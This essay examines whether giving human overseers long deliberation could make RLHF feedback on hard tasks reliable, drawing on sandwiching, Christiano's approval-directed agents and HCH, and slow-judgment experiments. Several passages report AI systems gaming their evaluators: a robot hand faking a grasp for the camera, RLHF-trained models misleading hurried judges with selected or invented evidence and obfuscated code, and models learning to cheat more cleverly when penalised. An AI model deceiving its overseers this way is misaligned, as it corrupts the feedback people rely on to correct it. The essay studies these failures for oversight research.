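# Letting a human overseer think for a long time: can extended deliberation make feedback on hard tasks reliable?

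## A contract, a lawyer and a year of study: the idea and its premises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its work. A person, called the overseer, says which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is, and training then pushes the system towards the sort of work the overseer favoured. RLHF did much to turn language models, which start out as predictors of the next word, into usable chatbots. It depends on the overseer being able to tell good work from bad. Most adults can do that for a thank-you letter, but few can do it for a long proof or a merger agreement, and hardly anybody can do it in the few minutes that a rating job allows.

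One proposed way to make human feedback on hard tasks more reliable is to give the overseer more time. A quick judgment takes seconds or minutes, while a considered judgment is what the same overseer would conclude about the same item after long thought, study and research. If a non-expert with a year to learn the field would judge as well as an expert, then human feedback on hard tasks is weak largely because overseers lack time, and researchers can look for ways to provide that time or to get the same benefit with less of it.

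### From judgments to a trained model

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot started by moving at random. Now and then a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one closer to a backflip. An algorithm fitted a reward function (a rule that gives each stretch of behaviour a number) to the picks so far, and standard reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn high numbers. The person next compared the pairs of clips whose ranking was most uncertain under that function. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 picks, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Human feedback was useful here because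 a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define.

Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score every answer. Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

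The reward model is there to save labour, since no team of contractors could rate every attempt a model makes in training. A standard way to fit one, called Bradley-Terry, gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices overseers made. The formula has no term for whether A is the better answer. If overseers reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher has been trained correctly, and it will repeat the overseers' mistake on every attempt it rates.

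RLHF is now one of several methods used at this stage of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. A developer can therefore train a model on arithmetic, or on code with a good test suite, without asking anyone's opinion. Many important tasks can't be checked by a program, and these still depend on human judgment. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, so training is prone to over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

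### What a fooled judge teaches

The 2017 experiments contained a small example. OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators rewarded this because a fake grasp looked as good as a real one from that angle, not because they were rewarding deception as such. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

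Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the same effect in text. They distinguish between the correctness developers want, the approval of a human with limited time, and the reward model score that training increases. Their subjects had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that subjects accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but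 still passed the simple tests subjects tended to try.

The models were small, with around 7 billion parameters, and for programming the team used a stand-in for a reward model that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. That makes the programming result less surprising than the reading one. For the reading questions, three to five people had settled each correct answer with no time limit, so the experiment showed hurried judges drifting away from unhurried ones. Wen and colleagues note that untimed expert judgment is the usual way to establish what is correct, but that it costs too much for large-scale training. Long deliberation would have to give developers judgments they can both trust and afford.

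The problem has grown along with the models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding, from many imperfect experiments, whether the next AI system is safe to release. They argue that training makes the problem worse because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, told reporters in October 2026 that the method "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In a series of public lectures a month later, he said that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise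 cheating, according to Wiblin's (2026) summary, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

Researchers call the search for something better scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. The older one, from 2016, is to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. The newer one, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. It makes sense to keep both, and to use the term for any method of judging AI work well when unaided humans cannot do so, or cannot do so at an affordable cost. The argument for long deliberation links the two definitions, because it treats a lack of human ability as something that enough human attention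 could repair. The 2026 paper finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### The exchange of March 2021

The argument comes from "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models", a post that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2021. Her example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than any layperson has read, yet it tended to continue a question about symptoms the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

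Cotra proposed practising on tasks where somebody already knows the right answer. The approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability at the task falls between those of two groups of people. The aim is to find a procedure that lets the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could have. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English might supervise one that translates into French.

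Bowman and colleagues later described the design in full. Non-experts work on the model, using whatever techniques they like, until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably. Experts come in only after that, to compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. They hope to arrive at a procedure that works on the first attempt without an expert, since everyone will be in that position once models outdo the best experts. The design depends on the experts being absent during training, so Bowman and colleagues even bar the non-experts from written material that experts have produced. Their own first trial, in which non-experts simply chatted with an unreliable assistant, gave encouraging results.

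In a reply to Cotra's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he expected any project that measured its success purely by human feedback to be useless or worse, because it would optimise its outputs to look good, and they would look good to investors and engineers too. He thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post because it confronts that danger, but he also thought it was very hard. He gave an 80% probability that solving it in a way that carries over from one field to another would require major conceptual progress on how to specify what a model should aim at.

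Cotra answered that people had not tried for long, and that the problem could still turn out to be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard. Wentworth disagreed, saying people had been trying for centuries. His example was a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner has a rough idea of what he wants but knows no law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. In the analogy, the owner is the non-expert overseer, the lawyer is the model, and the expert is a rarer kind of business owner who also knows contract law. Solving the sandwich problem would mean getting the ordinary owner and his lawyer to produce as good a contract as the expert owner would have written alone. Wentworth thought such pairs usually don't manage this. He had seen the same thing first-hand with product designers who could not code and the engineers who built for them, and with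 borrowers and well-meaning mortgage salesmen.

The example works because nobody in it is dishonest, and the lawyer may be trying his best. The difficulty arises because the relevant knowledge is split between two people. The lawyer understands contracts, but what counts as a good one depends on what the client knows, and the client cannot read a contract.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment research, suggested letting the human who gives feedback think for a long time. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year, he wrote, might do just as well as the owner who was an expert already. In ordinary life this is too expensive. With AI there is hope of getting the benefit anyway, and Shah mentioned iterated amplification, a scheme that trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the current model and then repeats the process with the improved one.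 (The commenters went straight on to argue about whether many short thinkers add up to one long one.)

In Shah's reply, the owner learns enough law to read the contract himself, so nobody has to extract his wishes and convey them to the lawyer. An overseer's job is also somewhat easier than the one in the story, because he has to judge a draft that somebody else wrote, which may take less legal knowledge than writing one. However, Shah's owner would break the rules of sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues state them, by using a textbook. This hardly matters for contracts, where good textbooks exist, but it matters a good deal for work beyond every living expert, where the overseer would have to spend the year discovering things nobody yet knows.

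### Four premises

Shah's reply is three sentences long and holds at least four claims, one of which he did not need to state.

The study premise is that a non-expert with enough time would judge as well as an expert. This is false if expertise depends on something that time with the material does not supply, such as years of practice in which mistakes are corrected. It is also false if a person could never understand some work, however long they studied it. Another commenter on Cotra's post was already worried about tasks that people "couldn't understand" even after years of study.

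Shah conceded in passing that giving overseers that much time is too expensive in practice. This cost premise would be false if a developer could train a good model on a small number of slowly reached verdicts and could afford them. That developer would also have little need for a cleverer method.

If the cost premise holds, the proposal also needs the substitution premise, which is that a cheaper procedure can produce the same verdicts as long deliberation. Iterated amplification is one candidate. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human with limited time. A developer might also train a model to predict what an overseer would conclude after long thought. The substitution premise is false if these procedures match long deliberation on easy items but produce different verdicts on items where quick judgments go wrong, because those are the only items on which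 anyone needs the procedures.

The last premise, the authority premise, is that the verdict reached after long deliberation is the right one to train on. This seems obvious in the contract story, where the owner wants roughly the same things after a year of reading law as before and can better judge whether the contract secures them. The premise is false if long thought can lead people into confident error, or can change what they want so much that the verdict no longer reflects the wishes the training was meant to serve.

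The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If only the substitution premise fails, the considered judgment is still a good standard but is impractical to apply. If the authority premise fails, even a perfect substitute would reproduce the wrong verdict easily and at scale. Sandwiching can test the study and substitution premises wherever experts are available to score the result. It is much less useful for testing the authority premise, because the experts' verdict is used as the standard. On questions that no expert can settle, further thought may be the only way to check the conclusions of a year of thought.

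## What counts as a person's considered judgment

All four premises concern a verdict that almost nobody gives. Shah's business owner, for example, does not actually take the year off. A developer who wants to train on the owner's considered judgment therefore has to specify how much thought would precede the hypothetical verdict, what books and helpers the owner would have, and what scale the verdict would be on. Christiano made an early attempt at this in 2014, when he sketched an AI system that would choose every action by predicting such a verdict.

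### Arthur and Hugh

His essay *Approval directed agents* has two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

Here *r(a)* is the rating Hugh would settle on for action *a*. Arthur predicts most of these ratings without Hugh ever giving them, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, even when he is away. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give after thinking for far longer than the decision would justify in practice.

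Christiano contrasted Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best serves its goal. In chess, a good goal-directed player makes good moves, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twenty moves. If Hugh would still call it a blunder after studying the board for an afternoon, Arthur won't play it. Arthur also can't play a move that Hugh would approve of without finding it first. Because an action has to look good to both of them, whichever of the two is less able limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

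Christiano suggested several ways to raise Hugh's side of that limit. The hypothetical Hugh can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate Arthur's smaller choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and Hugh would think in depth about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

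A critic of iterated amplification who likes this part of Christiano's work argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that the limit remains a serious problem. An AI system inventing new nanotechnology would consider plans based on concepts its supervisor has never encountered, and a learned imitation of the supervisor would not understand them either. Real people could not do the evaluating instead, because the work might require billions or trillions of judgments. One reader replied that the AI must have built any sound new concept out of older ones, so developers could reward it for explanations the simulated supervisor understands. How serious the problem is depends largely on what "at length" allows. The critic has today's human in mind, but a Hugh who could study plasma physics for ten years before rating the plan would set a higher limit, if the study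 premise is true.

### From a first guess to h*

In his talk *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans wrote $h(x; t)$ for a person's judgment of item *x* after thinking for time *t*. The person's considered judgment is $h^*(x)$, their judgment after long deliberation and research, for example five days of it.

In his example, a judge called Alice gives the probability that a political statement is true. One statement is Mitt Romney's boast in 2012 that he had cut the state's government as governor of Massachusetts.

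| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice dismisses the Sharia claim at once and never has reason to change her mind, so a developer could use her quick judgment and save the five days. On the Keynesian claim, nine minutes of work doesn't change her judgment, but long research moves it to 20%. On the Romney claim, she moves slightly in the wrong direction between her third and fourth judgments. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a developer can't find $h^*$ by extrapolating from the first few judgments.

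The notation doesn't guarantee that $h^*$ is true. Alice may misread a budget on the first day and build on the mistake for the other four. If a developer could get the true answer to a purely factual question, they would have no reason to want $h^*$. Evans still targeted it, partly because the judgments that ultimately matter depend on preferences, which are not true or false.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student rating a video lecture. Hours of checking can expose factual errors, but the rating also depends on what the student hopes to learn, so two equally careful students could rightly disagree. The notation in this later work includes the person, with $h(q, u, t)$ standing for user *u*'s judgment of question *q* at time *t*. The team also asked researchers to rate how useful a machine-learning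 paper was for their own work, a task with no objectively right answer, but volunteers supplied too little data. A contract raises both kinds of question, since a court can settle what a clause means but only the owner can say how much risk he is willing to take.

The other reason was practical. For the political statements, the researchers' answer key came from professional fact-checkers, who are sometimes wrong. Evans and colleagues remark that such a "ground truth" is just an especially slow judgment by an expert. That is fair, but the expert is not Alice, so using the fact-checker's verdict as a stand-in for her $h^*$ assumes that Alice, given enough time, would reach the same verdict. This is the study premise again, introduced here by the choice of data.

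### A few days and an oracle

Many questions need more than five days of thought. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tried to define a verdict that would not depend on how much one person can do in a single sitting.

He imagines being given a question *Q* and a few days to answer it. He may use any method he normally would, including reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. He can also put any other question *Q′* to an oracle, which immediately returns his own considered judgment about *Q′*. That judgment is whatever he would have written if he had been given *Q′* instead, with the same few days, methods and oracle.

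Chess shows how this can work, even though it looks circular. Suppose *Q* is whether White, who is to move, can force a win from some position. A person with a few extra days and no oracle would study the promising lines and form an opinion. With the oracle, he can list White's legal moves and ask, for each one, whether White still wins once Black is to move. If any answer is yes, he writes yes. In the sessions that determine the oracle's answers, he lists Black's replies and asks about each of them. The chain ends at positions where the game is over and he can read the result off the board. Each session requires only knowing the rules and keeping careful notes, but if the answers for those final positions are right, so are all the answers that depend on them. Arthur was limited by Hugh's mediocre judgment of chess moves, but with this oracle Hugh would probably judge them perfectly.

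Extra time on its own gives a person a longer train of thought, but he still has to keep all of it in his head. With the oracle, he can consider every possibility instead of guessing which ones matter. He can ask which method suits the question, what he has overlooked, and whether his next step might introduce an error. He can even finish a computation that would take centuries by carrying out one step, writing down the new state, and asking the oracle what the result will be from there.

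Christiano wrote *J* for the oracle, and $R^J(Q)$ for the answer he would give to *Q* with *J* at hand. Then *J* reflects his considered judgment if

$$J(Q) = R^J(Q) \quad \text{for every } Q$$

Thinking further with *J*'s help just leads back to *J*'s answers. He cites Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that some *J* always satisfies this condition, provided it may answer at random. To see why randomness is necessary, suppose a person resolves to answer one yes-or-no question with the opposite of the oracle's answer. A definite answer from the oracle can never match his. But if the oracle answers yes with probability *p*, he answers yes with probability 1 − *p*, and these probabilities are equal when *p* is one half.

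The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one such *J*, which is a weakness. Chess positions can repeat, so two sessions might each rely on the other's answer, and a false "White wins" could then satisfy the equation just as the true answer does. Christiano also worried that an answer might corrupt whoever read it into writing it down again, and so spread from question to question. His intuition was that a careful person could remove errors faster than they arose.

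Christiano's other doubt was whether the person doing the thinking could make good use of the oracle. A four-year-old with the same oracle would have no better views on political economy and would still play chess badly. Christiano thought there was a good chance that adults with a few days to spare are different in kind, because they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to absorb the answer. This is plausible for chess, where the rules are all one needs, but he gives much less support for it in messier subjects. The oracle also can't supply facts that can't be found in any session. If he doesn't know the exact mass of Mars and can't find it out in a few days, his considered judgment won't include it, and the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment.

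In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he later gave the name HCH to a close relative of this construction. He called it the best precise model he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, though "pretty problematic".

### One clause, four kinds of deliberation

A few hours, five days, a year of law and an oracle differ in kind. "More deliberation" can mean at least four things, and they differ even when applied to a single contract clause. Suppose the business owner is buying software to run his warehouse and has to rate a clause that an AI system has drafted. The clause caps the supplier's liability for any loss at the fees he paid in the previous twelve months.

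He might get more time on this item. After three minutes the clause looks fair, since a small supplier can hardly promise to cover everything. Given an afternoon, he compares the limit, a year's fees, with the cost of a week in which nothing leaves the warehouse. He also notices that the limit will be zero on the first day, because he will have paid nothing. He can work this out without knowing any law. But if the courts would refuse to apply such a limit to deliberate wrongdoing, he won't learn that by rereading the clause.

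He could learn it by studying the field, which is what Shah had in mind. After a year of contract law, the owner knows which losses buyers usually exclude from a limit like this, and he sees that the draft does not exclude them. The year takes far longer than the afternoon, but it also helps him with every other contract he reads. In the notation of Evans and colleagues, an afternoon of rereading increases *t*, while a year of law in effect replaces *u* with a different judge, whose judgment is already better after three minutes.

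Tools and helpers can substitute for some of both. With a search engine, a spreadsheet and a lawyer on the phone, the owner might reach the same verdict in a morning. The verdict is still his own if he reads past cases and weighs them himself. But if he lowers the rating because the lawyer tells him the clause is bad, he is passing on the lawyer's judgment, and the rating is only as reliable as the lawyer. An AI helper that has learned to win his approval would be worse, for the reasons Wen and colleagues found in their experiments with hurried judges.

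The last possibility is idealised reflection over centuries. No overseer can do it, and it could change the question as well as the answer. An owner who had spent three hundred years thinking about what businesses owe one another might no longer want the clause that protects him best. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* relates such agents to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. Christiano's own earlier proposal of that kind relied on a process of reflection that he calls "truly outlandish" in the same piece.

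Evidence about one kind of deliberation is weak evidence about the others. An experiment that gives people nine minutes and a search engine tests the effect of a little time and a tool, and its results could be disappointing even if a year of study worked very well. The recursive definition combines several kinds of deliberation. Each session is a few days on one item, the oracle is an extraordinary tool, and Christiano hopes that all the sessions together will substitute for more reflection than anyone could do in a lifetime.

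### The bridge

Whichever kind of deliberation the overseer gets, he may end up knowing things that the AI system did not know when it acted, and this affects how he should rate its actions. Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse. Arthur, the AI system, puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Hugh uses the simplest scale, giving the best action 1 and every other action 0. The best action is to drive across if the bridge is sound and to stay off if it is going to collapse, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying off. He therefore drives across, as the ratings encourage, and about one time in a hundred he goes down with the bridge.

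Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the decision in light of what Arthur knew, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. Say that crossing a sound bridge earns 1, crossing a doomed one earns 0, and taking the long way round earns 1 − *c* in either case, where *c* is the price of the detour. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour only if

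$$1 - c > 0.99, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < 0.01$$

If Hugh thinks 0.9 is a generous rating for the detour and gives it that score, Arthur will still cross the bridge. If a collapse is more than a hundred times as bad as a wasted half-hour, the detour has to score above 0.99.

The pairwise choices of RLHF can fail in the same way. Suppose the overseers know the state of every bridge and prefer crossing to the detour in 99 cases out of 100, while the reward model has no more information than Arthur. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores crossing higher by ln 99, or about 4.6 points, because each choice records only which action was better, not by how much. Long deliberation can make this worse, because an overseer with three minutes would be about as unsure of the bridge as Arthur and might well choose the detour.

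The crude scale is harmless if Arthur can predict Hugh's verdict exactly, because he then already knows whether the bridge will hold. If he can't, it helps for Hugh to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities he was considering, and Hugh has to use part of his deliberation to work this out. When the stakes are high, Christiano also wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult the real Hugh occasionally, even if Arthur's prediction is correct, so that Arthur also asks when he is wrongly sure of the answer.

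### How long is long

In the simplest version of the scheme, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano preferred hours because they stay close to ordinary life. A few hours of thought are easier to predict than a few decades, and they leave less room for the thinker to arrive at strange beliefs or new priorities. He suggested one might even specify "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". But a few hours isn't long enough to learn contract law. Shah's year would perhaps be enough, and a harder subject might need several lifetimes.

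The hypothetical becomes hard to define over spans that long. A definition would have to settle whether the thinker ages, how much he forgets and whom he talks to, and different choices could produce different verdicts. In the discussion under Cotra's post, Christiano admitted that it is "not really clear" what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and described HCH as one way to make the phrase precise. He added that people who picture such a thinker tend to assume he would still be on their side at the end, but that neither HCH nor letting a real person live for 10,000 years would guarantee this.

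## What extra minutes do for a judgment

Researchers can easily measure how nine minutes of thought changes a judgment, though not how 10,000 years would. In 2017 and 2018, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked people the same question several times over a timed period and compared each person's later answers with their first guess. The table of Alice's probabilities was an illustration for this project.

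### Horseflies and politicians

The team used two tasks. In the first, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, using memory and rough arithmetic (known as Fermi estimation). One question was whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is under 371 miles. Another involved subtracting the top speed of a horsefly from the production budget of a *Star Wars* film. People had a scratchpad but were not supposed to look anything up. In the second task, people gave the probability that a claim by an American politician was true, and they could use a restricted version of Google. The claims and the answer key came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

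For a pilot, Evans and his collaborators hired 250 people for each task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after screening out those who failed a standard reasoning test. Each task had 500 statements, half of them true. People had to answer a Fermi question within 5 seconds and could then revise their answer within successive limits of 20, 80 and 320 seconds from the start. For political claims, the limits were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds.

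Accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59% at the first limit to 79% at the last, and on political claims from 56% to 65%. The base rates were 51% and 52%, so on politics, people with nine minutes and a search engine got only about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Even the most accurate fifth of them stopped improving after roughly 200 seconds.

People usually took much less time than they had, though, so the last figure describes what they do when allowed up to nine minutes to think. They also seldom changed sides. On political claims, 12% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The Fermi figures were almost the same, but many people started at exactly 50% on those questions, so they could later move to the correct side without changing sides.

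*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports a similar result for laboratory reasoning puzzles. When people answer quickly and then rethink, the vast majority of their final analytical answers are the ones they gave first. Guessing first may make people reluctant to change their minds. Everyone in the pilot had to guess before thinking, so the pilot can't show whether people who started with the research would have done better.

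### Confidence outran accuracy

The pilot's participants earned a bonus that depended on their squared error, where lower is better. If a person gives probability *p* to a statement, the squared error is $(1-p)^2$ when the statement is true and $p^2$ when it is false. Someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25 on every statement. The error for a wrong answer grows quickly with confidence, reaching 0.81 at 90% confidence.

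Suppose a person picks the right side of a question a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives the side they pick a probability of *c*. Their average squared error is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = c^2 - 2ac + a$$

Suppose someone is right on 56% of political claims after 20 seconds and is 55% confident each time. The formula gives an error of just under 0.25, about the same as answering 50% to everything. After nine minutes they are right on 65% of claims but 90% confident, so their error rises to 0.29 even though they are more accurate. At 65% accuracy, their error would be lowest, at 0.23, if they were 65% confident. Above 80% confidence, they would do better to answer 50% to everything.

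Those confidence levels are invented, but the pilot's results followed the same pattern. Confidence rose substantially in both tasks. On Fermi questions, most first answers were 50%, and most final answers were 0% or 100%. Squared error on the political claims tended to rise as people got more time, even though this lost them money. On Fermi questions, squared error tended to fall, but only for the more accurate participants.

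Whether this matters to a developer depends on the kind of label. If overseers only say which of two answers is better, the labels don't record their confidence, and the nine-minute verdicts are better training data because more of them are right. If overseers give ratings meant to reflect how sure they are, the extra minutes could make the labels worse.

### The larger dataset

Evans and colleagues stopped using Mechanical Turk for the main experiment. They had found it hard to design a payment scheme that got people to try, instead of answering 50% to everything, without also tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. Cheating may therefore explain some of the 20-point rise that was the pilot's best result, since people could look up the distance to Amsterdam in 320 seconds but not in five.

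The team instead recruited volunteers through social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The volunteers gave three judgments per question. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for the first, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third. On political claims the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, eight minutes in all. The dataset has 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 political ones from 594 people, but the median volunteer answered only five questions in each task.

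Slow judgments were again more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the team had hoped. The pilot had shown large differences in skill between participants. In the new data, each volunteer gave so few answers that skill was hard to tell from luck, and the team could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the volunteers were equally good.

The team wanted to see whether an algorithm could predict a person's slow judgment from fast ones. They trained several algorithms, first on all the slow judgments in the training data and then with slow judgments kept for only 3% of the question-and-person pairs. The errors below measure how far a prediction was from the person's final judgment, whether or not that judgment was right.

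| Prediction | Political claims, all slow judgments | Political claims, 3% kept | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| The average judgment, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

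Removing nearly all the slow judgments hardly hurt the predictions on political claims, but those predictions had little accuracy to lose. Even with all the slow judgments, the regression beat a constant 50% by only about a tenth. It did better on Fermi questions, and removing the slow judgments hurt it more there. In the pilot, Evans had held the total cost of human work fixed and varied how it was split. The models did better when more of the money went to slower judgments than when almost all of it went to the quickest ones.

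The regression was also among the best methods tried, although it ignored the question's wording and the person's identity. An algorithm like that can't help with a question nobody has answered yet, but a reward model constantly has to score new answers.

The third row of the table shows that predicting people would give the right answer with full confidence worked much worse than predicting 50% every time. After eight minutes, people were still hesitant or wrong so often that the truth was a poor guide to any one person's answer. The fact-checkers' verdicts therefore can't substitute for the volunteers' judgments at eight minutes. They might be a good guide to what the volunteers would have concluded after five days, but nobody collected those judgments.

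Evans and colleagues called the dataset problematic and thought it unlikely to be a good testing ground for predicting slow judgments. For a second attempt, they recommended tasks that need more thinking and research, and on which a little more work makes the answer a little better, since people won't put in effort they expect to be wasted. They also wanted practice questions, many more answers per person, and replies more informative than a single probability.

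The short time limits may also explain why there was only a small difference between judgments made in 30 seconds and those made in eight minutes. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the work with Evans's group at Oxford, describes a slow judgment as one that could take five hours. The slowest judgments in the dataset took eight minutes at most, so the small difference is weak evidence about what five hours would do.

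### An hour with the text

Reading produced a far larger gain. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Wen and colleagues later took their reading questions from it, and researchers have also used it to test judges who have AI help.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, many with literature degrees or teaching experience, and recruited 45 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. The workers answered the writers' questions in two ways. In the fast version, they read the question and its four options with no time limit, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In the slow version, they read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

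Hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time (guessing would have scored 25%), while unhurried readers gave the official answer 91.2% of the time. The design exaggerates this gap in two ways. Writers earned a bonus for each question that most hurried readers missed and most unhurried readers got right, so they were looking for questions on which time would matter. The official answer was also a majority vote of the unhurried readers and the writer, so the team was partly marking those readers against their own votes. The team dropped about 12% of the questions because they had no majority answer or seemed ambiguous.

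The team gave 367 of the questions to new readers, whose votes had not counted toward the official answers. The majority of three such readers matched the official answer 93.5% of the time. On the harder half of the set, the questions that most of the hurried readers had missed, the figure was still 89.1%. The fast and slow answers came from the same pool of workers, so better education can't explain the difference between them.

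The hurried readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% accuracy in the first round to 58.4% in the last, still with 45 seconds per question. Pang and colleagues attribute this to better search strategies. Dropping the weakest workers may also have raised accuracy, although the writers were learning to set harder questions at the same time. The rise of 19 points is twice the gain from nine minutes on the political claims.

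### Searching for the answer

Unlike a QuALITY reader, who knows that the answer is in the passage, someone checking a political claim has to find the evidence and decide whether to believe it, and more searching can make their judgment worse. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged news stories. Searching online about a false story raised belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so some of the effect may be a general tendency to believe whatever one has looked up.

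Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking into them online, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Whether searching helps plausibly depends on what people find. Evans's participants had a restricted search engine, and nobody has shown that bad search results caused their plateau. But a plateau would be unsurprising if people found a page in the first three minutes and then relied on it for the rest of the time.

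### Reasons for liking jam

The best-known evidence that thinking can hurt a judgment is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. Preferences correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for the students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Wilson and Schooler attribute this to people seizing on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, which may have little to do with why they liked the jam.

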